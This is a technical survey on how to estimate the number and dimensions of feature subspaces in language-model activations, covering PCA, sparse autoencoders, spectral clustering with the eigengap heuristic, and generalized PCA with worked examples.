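# Estimating the number and dimensions of subspaces in neural activation data

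## What is counted when activations are said to lie in subspaces

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one activation per token. An activation is a vector, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model that interpretability researchers often study, this activation space has 4,096 axes.

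Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes and how. Much of their work starts from the idea that an activation combines many features, meaning properties of the input such as the month that a sentence mentions, and that each feature varies only within a low-dimensional linear subspace of activation space. If so, a layer has some number of feature subspaces, each with its own dimension. Researchers have to estimate the number of subspaces and their dimensions from a sample of activations. Statisticians and computer-vision researchers faced the same problem long before, when they tried to sort photographs of faces or separate the moving objects in a video.

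### Subspaces, rank and principal component analysis

A linear subspace is a set of vectors in which adding any two members, or scaling any one, gives another member. Lines and planes through the origin are examples. A subspace's dimension is the number of independent directions needed to reach every point in it. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions among them, so rank equals dimension for noise-free points that span a single subspace.

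Noise breaks this agreement. Ten thousand points from a plane in 4,096-dimensional space have rank 2, but a little random error in every coordinate raises the rank to 4,096. The standard remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (Vidal, Ma and Sastry, 2012) explains that the subspace PCA returns minimises the sum of squared distances to the points. The user still has to decide how many directions to keep, often by looking for a sharp drop in variance or by keeping enough to reach a fixed share of the total, such as 95%.

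PCA also fits only one subspace. Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès (2014), in *Robust Subspace Clustering*, give the example of gene-expression measurements from cancer cells, where each type of tumour may have its own subspace. If the tumour types were known, one would run PCA on each group separately. Otherwise, PCA has to be run on the pooled data, which may not have low rank. In three dimensions, for instance, points from a plane and a line that crosses it together have rank 3, so PCA returns the whole space.

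### One subspace per activation, or several added together

The tumour example follows the union model, in which each data point lies in, or near, exactly one of several subspaces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write it as

$$x_i = U_{\ell(i)}\, z_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \ell(i) \in \{1,\dots,c\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the data point, $\ell(i)$ is a hidden label that assigns it to one of $c$ subspaces, the columns of $U_{\ell(i)}$ span that subspace, $z_i$ holds the point's coordinates in it and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The task is to recover the number of subspaces, their dimensions, a basis for each and the label of every point.

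In the sum model an activation has no single label. It is the sum of contributions from a few of many subspaces:

$$x = \sum_{j \in S} V_j\, z_j + \varepsilon, \qquad |S| = k \ll m.$$

There are $m$ subspaces, $S$ lists the $k$ that are active for this input, and each $V_j$ is a block, a small group of directions that are active or inactive together. This seems the more natural starting point for language models, since one token can carry a month, a grammatical role and a position in the line at once.

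The two models give very different counts for the same data. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, point out that the sum model is itself a union, with one subspace for every possible choice of active blocks. Suppose there are 100 blocks of dimension 2, with 3 active at a time, and that the directions of any three blocks are independent. Every activation then lies in one of

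$$\binom{100}{3} = 161{,}700$$

subspaces, each of dimension 6. A method that works perfectly under the union model should return 161,700 subspaces of dimension 6, and a method that works perfectly under the sum model should return 100 of dimension 2. Both describe the same set of points, so a bare statement that a layer has so many subspaces means little until one knows which model stands behind it.

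The union description also takes far more data to learn. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues note that no method can identify a subspace from fewer points than it has dimensions. Covering all 161,700 subspaces would therefore take at least 970,200 evenly spread activations, even though the subspaces are all built from the same 200 directions. Any two subspaces that share a block also intersect. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the older clustering tools do not apply to the sum model unchanged, because data points have no labels and one has to group the learned directions instead.

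### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool for the sum model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into coefficients $a_j$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds it as $\hat h = \sum_j a_j d_j$, where each $d_j$ is a direction of length one. Training minimises the reconstruction error while either penalising the coefficients or allowing only a fixed number of them to be nonzero. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 directions, eight and sixteen times the number of axes, with 64 to 256 directions active in most versions. Read as a union of subspaces, one for each possible set of 64 active directions, the smallest of these would contain about $10^{200}$ subspaces.

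An SAE is thus a sum model in which every block has dimension 1. The size of its dictionary does not estimate the number of feature subspaces, because the designer sets that size and training tends to spread a feature that needs two or more dimensions over many dictionary directions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, picked out 77 SAE directions in the language model Mistral-7B by their response to the names of months. The twelve that contributed most accounted for only 28% of the activity in that group.

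### Two meanings of a feature's dimension

The months are also the standard example of a feature with more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the results with PCA. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and in Mistral-7B, one group showed the twelve months around a circle in calendar order. In the ideal case, month $m$ sits at

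$$(\cos \theta_m,\ \sin \theta_m), \qquad \theta_m = 2\pi m/12.$$

One number, the angle, specifies a point on the circle, so the circle has intrinsic dimension 1. The smallest linear subspace containing the circle is a plane, so its linear dimension is 2. In the actual activations, the circle appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present and set the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole as a cone. The surface of a cone has intrinsic dimension 2 and linear dimension 3.

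Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, and would then count as two features. The circle counts as one feature of dimension 2, rather than two of dimension 1, because the cosine determines the sine up to its sign, however the axes are rotated. Real features fit these definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with graded scores. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Turning such a ranking into a count requires a cut-off, which the definition does not supply.

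The linear dimension of the months is itself less settled than the picture of a circle suggests. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. From this they derive that word embeddings, the vectors that simple language models assign to words, place the months along a closed curve of the form

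$$(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos 2\theta,\ a_2\sin 2\theta,\ a_3\cos 3\theta,\ \dots),$$

with amplitudes $a_n$ that shrink as $n$ grows. The position still depends on one angle, but the curve leans a little into further dimensions with every term. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found the first two pairs of terms in embeddings built from Wikipedia text. With two principal components the months form a circle, with three a saddle like a Pringles crisp, and with four a second circle on which the year goes round twice. Twelve points with their mean removed can span up to eleven dimensions. The months' linear dimension is therefore 2, 4 or more, depending on how small a component one is willing to count.

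A cleaner example of a wide gap comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model keeps track of the number of characters in the current line of text. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found a twisting curve of intrinsic dimension 1 in a six-dimensional subspace. Replacing only the part of an activation inside that subspace changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses the subspace. But the number six depends on a threshold of 95% of the variance. When Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 classifiers to detect the individual counts, six components captured only 82% of the variance of the classifiers' weights.

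Intrinsic dimension is also hard to establish, because a finite set of points does not determine the curve through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B is a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues had seen that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues found the same drift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and a phrase about rain moved the activation about as far. Moving an activation along the ring barely changed the hour that the model predicted. Weekdays in natural text fell into seven clusters with little between them. A set of seven points has intrinsic dimension 0, even if it spans a plane. The experiments covered only weekdays, but Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the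 months sit at the corners of a twelve-sided figure. Calling the calendar circle one-dimensional is therefore partly an idealisation, though the plane containing it can be measured directly.

### Why the count needs a rule

Goodness of fit cannot determine the number of subspaces. Any data set fits perfectly into a single subspace, the whole space if necessary. It also fits perfectly into a set of lines through the origin, one for each point. Many other descriptions between these extremes are exact or nearly exact.

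Describing data with the correct subspaces can take fewer numbers than using one subspace for all the points or a separate line for each. Suppose 300 noise-free points lie in three dimensions, half on a line and half on a plane. A single three-dimensional subspace requires three coordinates per point, or 900 numbers. Using 300 lines also requires 900, because each line needs two numbers for its direction and one for the point's position on it. Using the correct line and plane requires 150 coordinates for the points on the line, 300 for those on the plane and four numbers to specify the two subspaces. That total of 454 numbers, plus a yes-or-no label for each point, is about half of what either alternative requires.

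No small description fits noisy data exactly, so researchers have to decide how much added complexity a given reduction in error justifies. The more heavily they weight error, the more subspaces they find, or the larger those subspaces are. Without a rule for this trade-off, they choose the numbers themselves. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a relative of the union model to Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B, in which each region of activation space has its own centre and its own directions of variation around it. It used 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and gave every region ten directions, as a compromise between detail and computation. The regions grew narrower as their number rose, but they were often easy to interpret at all three counts, so quite different counts can evidently yield interpretable regions.

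### The multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis

Most recent work on language models assumes some version of the sum model. Its ancestor is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular directions. Engels and colleagues extended it from directions to subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi state the extended version as

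$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{F} V_i z_i + \xi,$$

where $F$ is the number of features, the $d_i$ columns of $V_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$ and $\xi$ is noise. At most $s$ features are active at once, with $s$ much smaller than $F$. The subspaces are also nearly perpendicular: the cosine between any direction in one and any direction in another is at most a small number $\mu$. They add that $d_i$ is the linear dimension and may exceed that of the curve or surface inside.

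In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional manifolds (smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives). They then assume that each manifold lies in a linear subspace of dimension $b$, with the same $b$ for all manifolds. They stress that this assumption is restrictive, because a curve can wind through many dimensions. They also note that reconstruction error alone would favour a large $b$, so this model also needs a rule to limit dimension.

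If the hypothesis holds, PCA on all activations together cannot reveal $F$, because the rank of the data is at most the number of axes, even when there are more features. The hypothesis also does not guarantee that the features can be recovered. Dalili and Mahdavi guarantee recovery if $s < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. With 64 active features, $\mu$ would have to be below 1/127, but among 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions some pair must have a cosine of at least about 1/68. The guarantee therefore does not apply, though recovery may still succeed in practice because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary. Superposition in large language models is also unproven. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so their success is weak evidence for it.

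### Five approaches to the estimate

Spectral methods link data points that seem to share a subspace and estimate the number of clusters from the largest gap between the eigenvalues of the resulting graph. Polynomial methods represent a union of $n$ subspaces as the set of points where certain polynomials of degree $n$ equal zero, and obtain each subspace's dimension from the polynomials' derivatives. Description-length methods choose the number and dimensions that allow the shortest encoding of the model and the data together. Block-learning methods train a network like an SAE, but with blocks of directions instead of single directions, then count the blocks it uses and the dimensions each one fills. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the intrinsic dimension around a point from the distances to its closest neighbours, but do not count subspaces.

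## Counting subspaces from gaps in the spectrum of a similarity graph

If we knew the hidden labels of the union model, we could easily find the number of subspaces and their dimensions. Spectral methods therefore treat counting as a clustering problem and look for the groups first. These methods are useful because the user doesn't need to know the number of subspaces or their dimensions in advance. The dimensions can differ between subspaces, and their sum can exceed the number of axes.

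Spectral methods build a similarity graph with one node per data point, then infer the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. They need a measure of similarity other than the closeness that ordinary clustering algorithms use, because two points in the same plane can be far apart on opposite sides of the origin, and points from different planes can be very close together near where the planes cross.

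### Joining points that share a subspace

Elhamifar and Vidal's sparse subspace clustering (SSC) algorithm joins each point to the points that best reconstruct it. If the points in a $d$-dimensional subspace are well spread out, each is a linear combination of $d$ others. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two other points from the same plane are enough to reconstruct a point, but it might take thousands of points from unrelated subspaces. The combination with the fewest points therefore tends to use only points from the same subspace.

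Finding the shortest recipe is computationally intractable, as Tierney, Guo and Gao (2015), in *Segmentation of Subspaces in Sequential Data*, point out. SSC instead minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which also leaves most of them at zero. Soltanolkotabi and Candès (2012), in *A Geometric Analysis of Subspace Clustering with Outliers*, write the problem for point $x_i$ as

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_j |z_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Xz = x_i,\quad z_i = 0.$$

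The columns of $X$ are the data points, $z$ holds the coefficients, and the condition $z_i = 0$ prevents $x_i from being used in its own reconstruction. After solving this problem for every point, SSC joins points $i$ and $j$ by an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the coefficient of $j$ in the reconstruction of $i$, plus the absolute value of the coefficient of $i$ in the reconstruction of $j$. For noisy data, a penalty on the reconstruction error replaces the exact condition $Xz = x_i$.

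*Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (Heckel and Bölcskei, 2013) builds the graph with less computation. The method scales every point to length one, computes its inner products with all the others and connects it to the $q$ points with the largest absolute inner products. It uses absolute values because a point and its mirror image through the origin lie on the same line. Each edge has weight $e^{-2\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two points' lines through the origin, which falls from 1 for parallel points to about 0.04 for perpendicular ones. The method works when points from the same subspace usually have larger absolute inner products than points from different subspaces, which depends on the affinity between the subspaces.

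SSC needs much more computation than thresholding because it solves one optimisation problem per data point, each with as many unknowns as there are points. In *Noisy Subspace Clustering via Matching Pursuits* (Tschannen and Bölcskei, 2016), SSC took about 60 seconds to sort 640 photographs of ten people's faces, and thresholding took less than one. But thresholding put 41% of the photographs in the wrong group, against 21% for SSC, even though both algorithms were given the number of people. Heckel and Bölcskei also found SSC more accurate in most of their comparisons.

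### From the graph to a count

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The matrix that matters here is the normalised Laplacian,

$$\mathcal{L} = I - D^{-1/2}\, W D^{-1/2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $W$ holds the edge weights $w_{ij}$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $D_{ii}$ is the sum of the weights at node $i$. For any vector $f$ with one number per node,

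$$f^\top \mathcal{L} f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \left( \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{D_{ii}}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{D_{jj}}} \right)^2.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so no eigenvalue is negative. An eigenvalue is zero only if every term is zero, which means the ratio $f_i/\sqrt{D_{ii}}$ is equal at both ends of every edge. The ratio is therefore constant within each connected component, a set of nodes that have paths to one another but no edges to the rest of the graph. It can take a different value in each component, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of components. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) derives this standard result in the same way. If each component contains all the points from exactly one subspace, the number of zero eigenvalues also equals the number of subspaces.

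Noise spoils this count easily. A single edge between two components merges them, however small its weight, and one of the zeros disappears. A weak edge moves that eigenvalue only slightly above zero, though, so a large jump should still separate it from the rest. The eigengap heuristic puts the $N$ eigenvalues in increasing order and takes the position of the largest jump as the estimate:

$$\hat{L} = \underset{i=1,\dots,N-1}{\arg\max}\ (\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i).$$

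Suppose that six points form two triangles, and that every edge within a triangle has weight 1. Now join each point to its counterpart in the other triangle by an edge of weight $\varepsilon$. The weights at every node add up to $2 + \varepsilon$, and the eigenvalues are

$$0,\quad \frac{2\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon},\quad \frac{3}{2+\varepsilon}\ \text{(twice)},\quad \frac{3+2\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}\ \text{(twice)}.$$

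| Cross-edge weight $\varepsilon$ | Eigenvalues | Largest jump | Estimated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1.50, 1.50, 1.50, 1.50 | 1.50, after the second | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.10, 1.43, 1.43, 1.52, 1.52 | 1.33, after the second | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.40, 1.20, 1.20, 1.60, 1.60 | 0.80, after the second | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 0.67, 1.00, 1.00, 1.67, 1.67 | 0.67, after the first and the fourth | 1 or 4 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ only one eigenvalue is exactly zero, but the largest gap still comes after the second eigenvalue by a wide margin, correctly indicating two groups. The margin shrinks as the cross edges strengthen. Above $\varepsilon = 0.75$ the largest gap no longer comes after the second eigenvalue, and the heuristic cannot distinguish between one group and four.

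Tierney and colleagues describe an alternative method that counts the singular values of the weight matrix above a user-chosen threshold. The eigengap method doesn't need a threshold, but it gives a count for any graph, even one with no clear groups.

### Why correct edges do not guarantee a correct count

The first row of the table would be the same if all six points came from a single plane and the graph had failed to link the plane's two halves. The count would then be 2 instead of 1, even though no edge would join points from different subspaces. A correct count also requires the points of each subspace to stay connected among themselves.

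The number of neighbours per point has to balance these two requirements. With too few, the points in a subspace split into separate components, and with too many, edges connect different subspaces. Heckel and Bölcskei prove that thresholding can satisfy both requirements when there is no noise and the points are spread uniformly at random over the directions in each subspace. If no two subspaces intersect, each contributes enough points and $q$ lies in a suitable range, then with high probability every subspace forms exactly one connected component, so the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of subspaces. A second theorem allows the subspaces to intersect if their affinity is low.

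The suitable range is demanding on paper. The lower limit on $q$ is a little more than

$$6\,(12\pi)^{d-1} \log n,$$

where $d$ is the largest dimension and $n$ the largest number of points in any subspace. For $d = 6$, as in the character-count subspace of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the factor in front of the logarithm is already above 450 million, and a subspace has to contain more points than each of them has neighbours. Heckel and Bölcskei regard this growth with $d$ as an artefact of their proof, and their simulations suggest that the necessary $q$ may even fall as $d$ rises. Some growth with the sample is unavoidable, however: if $q$ is too small a multiple of $\log n$, the points of a subspace almost certainly fail to form one component once $n$ is large.

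The theorem also concerns the number of zero eigenvalues, and the largest jump does not always come right after them. If the points in a subspace are only weakly connected to each other, they produce an additional small, nonzero eigenvalue, and the largest jump may come after that one.

It is much easier to guarantee that there are no false edges. For SSC, Soltanolkotabi and Candès consider subspaces of dimension $d$ with random orientations in a space with $n$ axes, and noise-free points at a density of $\rho$ per dimension. With high probability no edge is false if

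$$d < \frac{c^2 \log \rho}{12 \log N}\, n,$$

where $N$ is the total number of points and $c$ is a constant that one can set to $1/\sqrt{8}$ if the points are dense enough. Take 1,000 subspaces of dimension 10 in a space with 4,096 axes, and about 1,000 points on each. If 100 points per dimension count as dense enough, the condition allows dimensions up to 14, so this case satisfies it comfortably, although the dimensions add up to 10,000. This is an impressive result for data that follow the union model. It does not show that each subspace stays in one piece, and so it does not guarantee the count.

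For thresholding with noise, too, Heckel and Bölcskei prove only that there are no false edges. In 2016, Tschannen and Bölcskei knew of only two guarantees of fully correct clustering for this family of methods, the noise-free result for thresholding and one for SSC with an extra processing step.

The assumption that points spread evenly over each subspace matters a great deal for neural networks. Heckel and Bölcskei give the example of a plane in which most of the points lie near two directions, which can sensibly be described as one plane or as two lines. The seven weekday clusters that Gupta and colleagues found are a more extreme case. A nearest-neighbour graph of these points could easily split into seven components, giving an estimate of seven subspaces, although a researcher looking for features would want to find one plane.

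### How the gap behaves in simulations

The proofs don't cover the noisy case, so the best evidence that the eigengap works there comes from simulations. Soltanolkotabi and Candès generated 20 randomly oriented subspaces of dimension $d$ in a 50-dimensional space, with $4d$ noise-free points on each, and set $d$ to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. When $d$ was below 10, SSC produced no false edges and the smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero. At higher dimensions false edges appeared and the gap narrowed, but the largest jump gave the correct count of 20 every time. At $d = 25$, each subspace has half as many dimensions as the whole space, and the subspaces' dimensions add up to ten times that of the whole space.

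The test with noise used 10 subspaces of dimension 20, again in a 50-dimensional space, with 80 points on each subspace. It added a random vector of fixed length to each unit-length point and then rescaled the result. The length of the added vector ranged from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05. This setting produced false edges even without noise. The gap shrank as the noise grew, but the heuristic found the right number of subspaces at all nine noise levels.

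They also compared SSC with an older method that takes the graph's weights directly from a singular value decomposition of the data. With 10 subspaces of dimension 10, both graphs showed a gap, but SSC's was wider. At dimension 30, the older method's graph had no detectable gap, with or without noise, while SSC's still had one. How the graph is built evidently matters at least as much as the rule for interpreting its eigenvalues.

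These results are good evidence that the heuristic works when the subspaces all have the same dimension and number of points, the points are evenly spread, and there are at most 20 subspaces. Activations are unlikely to be so regular. If they follow the sum model, their union description can also contain far more than 20 subspaces.

Von Luxburg tested less tidy data by drawing 200 numbers from four overlapping bell curves, joining each number to its 10 nearest neighbours and looking at the eigenvalues as the curves grew wider. With narrow curves, there was a clear jump after the fourth eigenvalue. With wider curves the jump was harder to see, and with the widest all the jumps were about the same size. In that last case, a person looking at a histogram of the numbers could not tell how many groups there were either. Von Luxburg concludes that the heuristic works well when clusters are pronounced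 but gives ambiguous results when they are not.

This can be an advantage, because a researcher who plots the eigenvalues will see the warning sign that no jump stands out. That sign is lost if a program reports only the position of the largest jump.

Von Luxburg is more concerned about how the graph is built, because spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to this and she knew of no well-founded rule for choosing the number of neighbours. If that number is small enough to split the graph into disconnected components, those components become the clusters, whether or not they are meaningful. She therefore advises choosing enough neighbours to keep the graph connected, or at least to leave far fewer components than the expected number of clusters. The number of zero eigenvalues then no longer gives the number of clusters, so the estimate relies on the gap alone.

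### From clusters to dimensions

The most direct way to obtain the dimensions is to run PCA on each cluster, with the usual cut-off for small components if the data are noisy. Clustering errors can inflate the results, since each point from another subspace can add an extra direction. In the face experiment, SSC and thresholding put a fifth or more of the photographs in the wrong group, which could affect the ranks considerably.

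Tschannen and Bölcskei studied another way, which gives a dimension for each point before any clustering. It uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy alternative to the optimisation in SSC:

1. Start with the point itself as the remainder.
2. Select the other data point that has the largest absolute inner product with the remainder.
3. Subtract from the original point everything that a combination of the selected points can reproduce, and call what is left the new remainder.
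4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remainder is shorter than a threshold $\tau$.

Without noise, and with subspaces that are far enough apart, the procedure stops after at most $d$ selections, because the selected points then span the subspace and leave no residual. Noise always leaves a residual, so the threshold has to match the noise level. The number of selected points then indicates the dimension.

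Stopping too late adds false edges to the graph, between points from different subspaces. Tschannen and Bölcskei give the example of a plane and a line at an angle of about 50 degrees to it. After two selections from the plane, the remainder of a noisy point in the plane is almost perpendicular to the plane, so the third selection comes from the line.

Their theorem guarantees only that, under suitable conditions, each point selects at least some constant times $d/\log n$ points from its own subspace, where $n$ is the number of points in that subspace. It sets no upper limit on this number and does not rule out selecting points from other subspaces.

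Their simulation, which used 300 axes and four subspaces of dimensions 20, 40, 60 and 80 with four points per dimension, gave more encouraging results. The number of correct selections was roughly proportional to the dimension, and for a well-chosen $\tau$ there were almost no false ones. But the constant of proportionality changed with $\tau$, so the procedure estimates the ratio of two subspaces' dimensions more reliably than the dimensions themselves.

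The threshold also requires an estimate of the noise, and it is unclear what should count as noise in activations. When the noise level is unknown, Tschannen and Bölcskei recommend a fixed limit of 5 to 10 selections, but the number of selections then no longer measures dimension. They supplied the true number of subspaces in all of their experiments, so their results do not test the eigengap as a way to estimate it.

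### Clustering the directions of sparse autoencoders

Under the sum model, an activation has no single label, so language model researchers have clustered the directions in an SAE's dictionary instead. They hope to group together the directions across which training has spread the same feature.

Engels and colleagues measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. For GPT-2, they set the number of clusters to 1,000 by hand, and they did not assign every cluster a rank. A forum post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the interesting finding is the order of the days around the circle, since neither high similarity nor a shared subspace would imply it. The clustering only found the group of directions in which that order became visible.

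Cosine similarity can fail to show that two directions lie in the same subspace. Two perpendicular directions in the same plane have a cosine similarity of zero, like two unrelated directions. The perpendicular pair ends up in the same group only if other directions in the plane form a chain between them.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) avoids this problem by using k-subspace clustering, which resembles k-means but represents each cluster by a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centre. Perpendicular directions can then belong to the same cluster as long as one subspace fits both.

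Levinson looked for belief geometries. Earlier work had trained small language models on sequences from processes with hidden states and found that the models' activations encode how probable each hidden state is. With three states, for example, the activations fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the points between the corners represent probability split among the states. Levinson searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents (simplices) in Google's Gemma-2-9B, using an SAE with 16,384 directions.

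Levinson again set the number of clusters in advance, running the clustering with 512 and with 768 clusters (about 32 and 21 directions per cluster), and kept clusters with an estimated rank of at least 3. The paper gives no method for estimating that rank. For each remaining cluster, Levinson fitted simplices with 2 to 7 corners to the activations reconstructed from its directions and looked for an elbow, the point beyond which extra corners reduce the error only slightly. This left 13 candidates for closer study, of which 11 were triangles (intrinsic dimension 2) and 2 were tetrahedra (intrinsic dimension 3). The elbow therefore gives a dimension, but it is the dimension of a fitted shape and depends on a judgement about where the error curve flattens.

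Levinson tested whether a position inside the simplex predicts the model's next token better than the best single direction in the cluster. Five of the 13 candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior. None of the three randomly formed control clusters passed, according to the text and the figures in the results table, although the table's caption says one did. Levinson also tried to steer the model's output by pushing activations towards chosen corners. The best candidate, which seems to track grammatical person, scored 0.42, while the controls scored as high as 0.36. Levinson calls all of this evidence preliminary.

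The tests assess whether a given cluster is meaningful, not how many such clusters exist. Of the five clusters that passed, four came from the run with 512 clusters and one from the run with 768. A trial on a small model with five known processes does not settle the question either. The procedure recovered all five processes in the best of many settings, which used six clusters, but someone who did not already know the answer would have had no way to pick that setting.

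## Counting subspaces by fitting polynomials

Spectral methods count subspaces by finding groups of points. Generalized principal component analysis (GPCA), the method of Vidal and colleagues, instead fits polynomial equations that hold for all the points, whichever subspace they belong to. Without noise, the number of subspaces and their dimensions can be computed exactly from the ranks of certain matrices.

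The points (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 5) lie on the two axes of the plane. No linear equation holds for all four, but they all satisfy $x_1x_2 = 0$, because a point on either axis has a zero coordinate. The polynomial $x_1x_2$ has degree 2 because it is the product of two linear factors, one for each axis.

The same construction works for hyperplanes, which are subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space. A hyperplane consists of the points where $b^\top x = 0$, with $b$ a vector perpendicular to it. A union of $n$ hyperplanes is therefore the set of points where

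$$p(x) = (b_1^\top x)(b_2^\top x)\cdots(b_n^\top x) = 0,$$

and the degree of $p$ is the number of hyperplanes.

### Reading the number from a rank

Multiplying out the product turns $p$ into a weighted sum of monomials, which are products of $n$ coordinates with repeats allowed. The weights enter linearly, so linear algebra can find them. GPCA first maps each point to the list of all its degree-$n$ monomials. For two coordinates and degree 2, the map is

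$$\nu_2(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2,\ x_1x_2,\ x_2^2).$$

With $D$ coordinates, the list has $M_n(D) = \binom{n+D-1}{n}$ entries. Let $V_n$ be the matrix with one such list in each row. A polynomial with coefficients $c$ is zero at every data point exactly when $V_n c = 0$, and a nonzero solution exists only if the rank of $V_n$ is below $M_n(D)$. The number of hyperplanes is the lowest degree at which this happens:

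$$n = \min\{\, i : \operatorname{rank}(V_i) < M_i(D) \,\}.$$

For the four points on the axes, the matrices are

$$V_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 3 & 0\\ 0 & 2\\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 9 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 4\\ 0 & 0 & 25\end{pmatrix}.$$

$V_1$ has full rank, 2 out of 2, so one line is not enough. $V_2$ has rank 2 out of 3, so there are two lines. The column of zeros in $V_2$ corresponds to the monomial $x_1x_2$, the polynomial we started from.

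The rule needs at least $M_i(D)$ points to rule out degree $i$. With fewer points, the matrix has fewer rows than columns and cannot have full column rank, so its rank drops whether or not the points lie on hyperplanes.

### Smaller subspaces and their dimensions

Feature subspaces usually have far fewer dimensions than hyperplanes, and the rule then fails. For example, two lines in three-dimensional space lie in a common plane, so the rank already drops at degree 1 and the rule gives a count of 1 instead of 2. If all the subspaces have the same dimension $d$, projecting the data onto $d+1$ dimensions fixes this, because each subspace becomes a hyperplane. Almost any such projection keeps the subspaces distinct and preserves their dimensions.

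The same test can find $d$ if it is unknown. One projects the data onto 2 dimensions, then 3, and so on. As long as the projection has $d$ dimensions or fewer, each subspace fills the projected space, so no polynomial vanishes on the data. The first projection in which the rank drops at some degree has $d+1$ dimensions.

GPCA recovers the subspaces themselves from derivatives. The gradient of a polynomial is perpendicular to the surface on which the polynomial is zero, and near a typical data point that surface contains the point's own subspace. The gradients of all the vanishing polynomials at a point $y_i$ in subspace $i$ therefore span every direction perpendicular to the subspace, which gives

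$$d_i = D - \operatorname{rank}\big(\nabla p_1(y_i), \dots, \nabla p_m(y_i)\big).$$

Vidal and colleagues illustrate this with a line along the $x_3$ axis and the plane $x_3 = 0$. Two polynomials, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$, vanish on both. At the point (0, 0, 1) on the line, their gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with rank 2, so the line has dimension $3 - 2 = 1$. At (1, 1, 0) on the plane, both gradients are (0, 0, 1), with rank 1, so the plane has dimension 2.

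Intersections between subspaces don't harm the fit, because a point on the crossing satisfies the polynomials like any other point. A similarity graph, by contrast, can acquire false edges where two subspaces cross. In the example of the two axes, adding the origin gives $V_2$ a row of zeros and leaves its rank unchanged. But the gradient of $x_1x_2$ is zero at the origin, so GPCA has to evaluate derivatives at points away from the crossing.

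### Subspaces of different dimensions

When the subspaces differ in dimension, the lowest degree at which the rank drops can be smaller than the number of subspaces. Vidal and colleagues take two lines in the plane $x_3 = 0$ and add a second plane that cuts across the first. The ranks are 3 out of 3 at degree 1, 5 out of 6 at degree 2 and 6 out of 10 at degree 3. The rank first drops at degree 2, which suggests two subspaces, because two planes are enough to cover all the points. A recursive version of GPCA sorts the points into these two planes and repeats the test inside each. The points in one plane then split into two lines, giving the correct total of three subspaces.

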